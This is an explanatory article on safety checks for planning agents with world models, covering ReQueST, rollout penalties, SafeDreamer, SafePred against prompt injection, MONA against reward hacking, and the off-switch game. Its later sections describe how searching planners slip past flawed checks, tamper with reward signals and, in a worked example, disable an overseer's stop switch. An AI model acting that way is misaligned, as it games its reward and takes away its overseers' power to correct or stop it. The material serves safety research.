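People have limited time for labelling, so ReQueST looks for four kinds of sequence to show them: ones that several copies of the reward model score differently, ones the model rates very highly, ones it rates very low, and ones unlike anything the person has labelled. The highly rated ones matter because a planner will seek out any outcome that its reward model overrates. At the fork, the planner with the outdated reward model would show a person its imagined trip down the left arm, and the person could correct the predicted reward from 4 to 1 before the agent moved.

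In one task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the final test. With methods that collected labels only for real behaviour, agents never came across the trap in training and failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one. However, the labels in these experiments came from a program that knew the true rewards, and people might find some imagined sequences hard to judge. Reddy and colleagues could make the sequences more realistic or more informative, but not always both. Realistic sequences worked best in a racing game, while the trap task required imagined positions that the agent could not have reached.

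In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the method with real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a simulated arena to provide data for the agent's world model. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching video clips generated by the model and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. The agent's task was to collect three apples without falling off the edge. To plan, it imagined 128 sequences of 100 steps, chose the best, carried out the first half and planned again.

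The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. A model-free agent collected all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning to stay on. ReQueST's training involved between a third and a twentieth as many unsafe events, all of them the contractors' own mistakes. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall, the finished agent was about as safe as before. It could avoid the edge without a model of falling because the contractors had given low ratings to imagined approaches to the edge.

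This works only if there are signs of danger before the harm happens. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go. People also have to recognise the harm when they see it, and their feedback may leave out part of what they want. For example, the contractors' curves rewarded the agent for being near an apple, so its best plan would have been to stand next to one forever. The researchers had to write an extra reward for eating the apple.

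### Penalising and rejecting unsafe rollouts

If designers can list the unsafe states in advance, software can look for them in the agent's rollouts. Checking only the present state may reveal the danger too late. A car moving too fast to stop before reaching a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable. They assume that an irrecoverable state always leads to an unsafe one within some number of moves H, so an agent that looks at least H moves ahead can find the danger in time to avoid it.

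Their method trains a policy on imagined rollouts. Once a rollout enters an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty C on every later move. The penalty has to be large enough that even the most rewarding route to disaster is worth less than the least rewarding safe one:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single move, and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty must exceed 1.49 if disaster follows within three moves, and 7.47 if it can take up to ten. Discounting shrinks distant harms, so a slower disaster needs a larger penalty.

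Thomas and colleagues also proved a safety guarantee for imperfect models. The model has to predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent has to plan for the worst of them. The agent will then choose a safe action as long as some action is worth at least as much in the worst case as receiving the smallest reward forever. The agent they tested did not meet these conditions. It averaged over several models because planning for the worst made it too cautious to explore. On four simulated robots, it still earned about as much reward as model-free safety methods, or more, with far fewer falls and similar accidents.

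A planner can also reject unsafe rollouts just before it acts. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost estimate to the kind of search PlaNet uses. The agent draws many sequences of actions and predicts the reward and safety cost of each. If too few stay under the cost limit, it keeps the ones with the lowest costs and searches again near them. Once enough do, it discards the others and looks for the highest reward among those that remain.

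Huang and colleagues built another version that plans only during training and then acts from a policy. Across five tasks in which simulated robots had to avoid collisions using camera images, this version earned about as much reward as an earlier safe agent called LAMBDA and scored 94.3 percent lower on a measure of safety violations. The version that plans while acting earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, while the trained policy was better at pushing a box precisely. They also found that the safety measure depended heavily on how the world model learned to reconstruct its observations.

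A limit on average cost can still allow a few severe accidents, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. If the limit is 1, one run in a hundred can have a cost of 100, as long as the others have a cost of zero.

### Checking what a computer agent is about to do

Language-model agents that operate computers can take actions that look sensible but cause harm much later. An agent setting up a programming project might change the computer's main version of Python. The project then runs, but other software that relied on the old version stops working.

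*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check for such cases. Before each action, a language model acting as the world model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts in words the action's immediate result and its effect on the rest of the task, then lists any rules that would be broken. A simple function turns that list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. The check does not use step-by-step rollouts, because the researchers consider long rollouts unreliable when web pages can change or contain attacks.

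They tested it with an agent based on GPT-4o on two benchmarks. OS-Harm covers the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks, while WASP covers only prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the rules and the percentage it completed.

| Protection | OS-Harm: followed rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed rules | WASP: completed |
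|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Safety rules in the agent's instructions | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard, which judges only the present situation | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

HarmonyGuard achieved most of SafePred's safety improvement on WASP without prediction. When judging individual actions in recorded WASP runs, SafePred was right 90.6 percent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent. Prediction seems to help more with delayed harms. On the OS-Harm tasks chosen for long-term risk, the agent followed the rules 93.2 percent of the time with HarmonyGuard or with no protection, and every time with SafePred. But a language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules, and those tasks left little room for improvement.

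Other designs try to use less computation for such checks. *SeerGuard* (2026), designed for phones, describes an action's likely effect in words instead of generating the next screen, then labels the action safe or unsafe. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the language model with a small network that keeps a running estimate of risk.

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, checking every action used 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agent alone on office tasks, and about three times as many on household tasks. Blocking risky actions raised the safety scores of all four agents on office tasks by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28 to 21 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash.

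The predictions also tended to miss more risks when they extended further ahead, sometimes with little change in overall accuracy. Accuracy can stay nearly the same because most actions are harmless. If 5 percent of actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95 percent accurate.

A high safety score can mean that the agent did very little. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B, its safety score rose to 90.1, but its score for completing tasks fell to 13.7. When they instead gave the model the real result of trying each action in an isolated copy of the environment, its safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. The agent still broke rules later in some tasks, so checking each step accurately is not enough to make the whole task safe.

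### Building constraints into the objective

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed making safety part of what the planner optimises from the start. In this design, the agent searches for actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost, which Huang and colleagues say reflects the agent's level of discomfort. Designers fix one part of the cost so that learning cannot change it, and a learned critic estimates how much of that part later states will bring. LeCun has since called the approach objective-driven AI. Its planner would have to satisfy built-in guardrails as well as carry out the user's task.

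A cleverly worded request may get around a language model's training to refuse harmful requests, but a guardrail of this kind applies whatever the user asks for. If it prohibits the left arm at the fork, the planner discards every rollout that enters that arm, however large the reward.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that this leaves the main technical problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write a fixed cost function that would make a highly capable agent care about people. Suppose the cost rises whenever the agent sees someone in distress. The agent could lower it by helping people, but also by avoiding them or making them hide their distress.

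Byrnes seems right that LeCun's proposal is not a complete solution, but guardrails can still be useful. SafeDreamer shows that a planner can satisfy a constraint once someone has defined it. The harms in these experiments, however, were easy to define, such as collisions, falls and breaches of written rules. Deception and manipulation are much harder to define, and a capable planner would have many more ways to follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose.

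LeCun also prefers world models that predict compressed representations instead of images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that perfect images should not be the aim, but argues that reconstructing images helps reveal what a representation has lost. This matters for guardrails because a rule against hitting pedestrians has no effect on a plan if the representation omits the pedestrian.

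### Limiting which rewards planning can pursue

Some plans raise the agent's reward by changing how the reward is calculated. Suppose a side room near the fork contains a control panel that sets the reward at the left end. A planner that scores each future by the reward it would receive there will favour setting the panel to 1,000 before going left. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed the remedy of scoring every imagined future with the agent's current reward function. The left end is then worth 4 whatever the panel is set to, so going to the panel only wastes moves.

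Rahtz and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. In a second version of their apple task, the environment signalled the reward through the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. The model-free agent pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high, and it hardly learned to collect apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It scored imagined images with its own reward model, so moving the blocks could not raise its score, but the contractors had also marked down going near the blocks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much each protection contributed.

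Scoring with the current reward function doesn't help if that function is wrong or if the agent can deceive the people who judge its work. MONA, a training method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2025, addresses schemes that take several steps. In one of their examples, a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach the model to write easy tests.

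MONA trains each step only on its immediate result and on an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Suppose a model gets a final reward of 1 if it writes weak tests and 0.6 if it writes thorough ones, but the overseer scores the weak tests 0.2 and the thorough ones 0.8. Training on the final reward favours weak tests, while MONA favours thorough ones because it doesn't use the final reward to train the step in which the model writes the tests. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, models trained with MONA did not learn the schemes that models learned under ordinary training.

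Under MONA, the agent won't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer can't see its value. MONA also restricts what training rewards but not what the agent can imagine, so a model that already plans far ahead could still do so.

### When a check fails

Every check on a rollout depends on what the world model predicts. Wang and colleagues describe a robot near an obstacle that it can no longer see. If the model's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path and the planner may choose it. A check based on the same prediction will not detect the error.

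Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose a check misses 1 percent of harmful plans, independently for each plan. One harmful plan has a 1 percent chance of passing. If the planner considers 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

The planner will then carry out a harmful plan if that plan scores higher than the safe ones, which can happen when the constraint rules out the quickest route to the reward. For the same reason, a check's average error rate can be misleading. Wang and colleagues note that a model may be well calibrated on average, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, but badly calibrated on the plans a planner selects.

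The 63 percent figure holds only if the check's mistakes are independent, and often they won't be. If the 100 plans are variations on one trick, the check may catch them all or miss them all, so the chance that at least one passes could be close to 1 percent. But if the check misses the trick, every version gets through, on this task and on later ones.

The chance can also be higher than 63 percent. A planner that searches for the highest score, or an agent that revises its plan after each rejection, moves towards plans that the check accepts, including those it accepts by mistake, rather than choosing plans at random. SafePred gives its agent an explanation with every rejection. This helps if the agent is trying to follow the rules, as Chen and colleagues assume, but it would also help an agent trying to get round them.

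A second check reduces the risk if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent checks that each miss 1 percent of harmful plans would both miss one in 10,000, so the chance that at least one of 100 harmful plans passes both is about 1 percent. Two checks that use the same world model are not independent, because neither can detect an obstacle missing from the model's predictions. Anyone who tampers with a shared world model could also make a harmful plan look safe to the planner and both checks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends comparing what the agent did with its objective and constraints, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. This comparison gives independent evidence, but it comes after the action, so it prevents harm only if someone can still reverse the result.

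Checks can make the world model less accurate. Wang and colleagues warn that when a safety system replaces an action, the agent's records may pair the proposed action with the result of its replacement. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a file and the check archives it instead. If the records list the action as a deletion, the model learns that deleted files can be recovered, and the next check may allow a deletion.

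### Whether a better planner would accept correction

People can also correct an agent while it carries out its plan, by stopping it or changing its goal. Whether planning makes an agent resist correction depends largely on whether its world model includes the people who might correct it.

Suppose an overseer has a switch that stops the agent on its way down the left arm, where the reward is 4. An agent whose model doesn't include the overseer won't plan to prevent the interruption, but it may still learn to avoid the overseer. After several interrupted trips, its model may predict that the left arm often fails to lead to the reward, and the planner will look for another route to the reward.

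An agent that models the overseer can compare plans that involve the switch. Suppose it predicts a 20 percent chance that the overseer will stop it, in which case it gets nothing. Going left is then worth 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59. If it can disable the switch in one extra move, the reward is four moves away and worth 0.729 × 4 = 2.92, so the planner disables the switch, without needing to be given a desire to survive. It would do this whenever it predicted more than a 10 percent chance of interruption, because the extra move reduces the reward's value by 10 percent. A planner with a horizon of three moves and no value function would never find this plan.

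Disabling the switch becomes less attractive if the agent is unsure of its goal and thinks the overseer knows better. Suppose it believes there is a 20 percent chance that the left end is really worth −10, and that the overseer will stop it only in that case. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 2.59, but disabling it is now worth 0.729 × (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10) = 0.87, so the agent leaves it alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game. The agent has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more certain of its goal, or if it comes to think that the overseer makes mistakes.

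Scoring imagined futures with the present reward function has a similar complication. If an agent foresees that people will change its reward function, it may resist, because its later choices would score badly by the present one. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present reward function will always stay in use, so it has no reason to prevent a change. But the agent could still have a reason to resist being switched off, if it predicts that this would stop it before it reached the reward.

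These arguments concern idealised planners, and the experiments on rollout checks did not test whether agents with longer horizons or broader models resist correction more. If the arguments are right, designers face a trade-off in deciding what the world model should contain. A check can reject plans that hurt people only if the model predicts what happens to people, but such a model may also predict what the overseer will do.
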